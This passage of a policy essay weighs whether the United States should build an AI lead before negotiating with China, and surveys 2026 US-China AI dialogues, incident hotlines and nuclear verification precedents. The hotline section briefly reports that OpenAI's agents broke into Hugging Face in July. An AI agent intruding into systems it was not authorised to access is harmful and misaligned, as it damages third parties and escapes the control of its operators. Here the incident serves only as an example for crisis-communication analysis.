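(*L*₂ − *L*₁)/(1 − *v*) months.

With a current lead of nine months and China at half the American speed, the United States would need another thirty months to build a two-year lead. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, it would take fifteen months, so negotiations could not start until early 2028. Anyone who expects AI to become dangerous within a year or two should be wary of waiting for a better bargaining position. The United States would also have to keep up its own speed in the meantime, while pacing would require it to slow down.

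Tighter controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Inspectors can trace American-designed chips more easily because a few suppliers make and sell them. Bessent says China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it can buy with a licence while it tries to build its own supply. If China succeeds, its chips will come from factories that foreigners cannot readily inspect. The controls may still be worthwhile to slow China, but each year of separate chip supply probably reduces what outsiders know about Chinese computing power.

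China's behaviour in nuclear diplomacy gives another reason for doubt. The Chinese article *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定* ("Arms control in great-power competition and global strategic stability") explains that China refused to join American and Russian nuclear talks because its arsenal was much smaller and it wanted the two larger powers to make deep cuts first. Haynes (2018) describes the same position and notes that China continued to enlarge its arsenal in the meantime. The wide gap between the arsenals did not lead China to negotiate. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the United States can slow China's access to chips but could not slow its production of warheads. Even so, China may respond to a wider AI gap by trying harder to close it.

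States could instead negotiate before the gap closes. Gottemoeller (2025) told senators that new nuclear talks would be valuable if they limited a Russian increase and controlled "a Chinese rush to parity". By this reasoning, the leading state should offer terms while its lead is still worth preserving. For AI, this would mean talking while neither country can be sure its lead will last, which is also when Daley thinks both might want warning.

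China has its own reasons to be interested in limits. Mahmood reports that its top spy chief has called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. But that fear might not lead to an agreement on frontier models. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts it can control such models, it may instead put adequate AI into equipment "from the barracks to the factory floor" and try to stop the United States from gaining much from its better models. A limit on training runs would not cover that strategy.

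### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Existing arrangements do not limit AI development. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

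On September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that Trump and Xi had finished their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. That night, the White House announced a dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the Chinese statement had nearly the same wording. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version.

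According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. Such an exchange could be useful if it were detailed, because the two countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous test result before they could agree on how to respond to one.

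Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed AI should not launch any major military operation without a human involved. He did not describe a separate session of the dialogue, and it remains unclear whether the planned November exchange took place. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

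The promise about military decisions would be very hard to verify, because the same targeting software can run with or without a person approving each attack. But it may not need much verification. Neither president wants software to start a war without his permission, so each has a reason to keep the promise even if the other does not. A country that secretly broke a limit on frontier training, however, might gain a great deal.

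### What hotlines and notifications can do

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They include no verification or enforcement and leave the balance of AI power unchanged.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline, a teletype link for written messages, in June 1963, while they still disagreed about test-ban inspections. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, an important message from Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship and not to join the fighting. He could do this without revealing a secret or giving up a weapon.

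In 1971, the superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. From 1988, they also gave at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. These measures made some mistakes less likely, but the world's nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than two decades after the first hotline opened.

A hotline for AI incidents could help in a case like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Suppose the victim had been a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials thought there was an even chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that American officials would always report an accident, and would falsely report half of all deliberate attacks as accidents. A call reporting an accident would then lower the probability that the attack was deliberate from 50 to 33 percent. If the Americans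 also sent technical records that they would always provide after an accident, but after only one in ten deliberate attacks, the probability would fall to 9 percent. However, the records might reveal how the American model worked.

The officials also need to know about an attack before they can use a hotline to explain it. The reporting deadlines in California's and New York's laws, which range from 24 hours to 15 days, may suit a regulator, but they are too slow for this. Washington would need much faster reports from companies, and Beijing would need the same from Chinese ones.

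According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still unclear in mid-November who would staff the US–China channel and what would happen after an alert. Such details can decide whether a warning works. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews. A channel is also of little use if officials will not answer it when relations are bad. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

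Formal inspections can break down for the same reason. New START allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, far more than Khrushchev offered in 1963. Albertson (2026) calls the treaty a "hollow shell" after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. He wants a new treaty to focus on inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits. The United States and China could similarly learn to monitor AI training before they try to restrict it.

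American and Chinese experts could start by testing their monitoring methods on a harmless training run in each other's countries, using old chips and a model that neither government minded revealing. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar during their dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. In 1988, American scientists measured an explosion at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Each team could compare its instruments with the host's, and the experiment helped bring the treaty that set the limit into force two years later.
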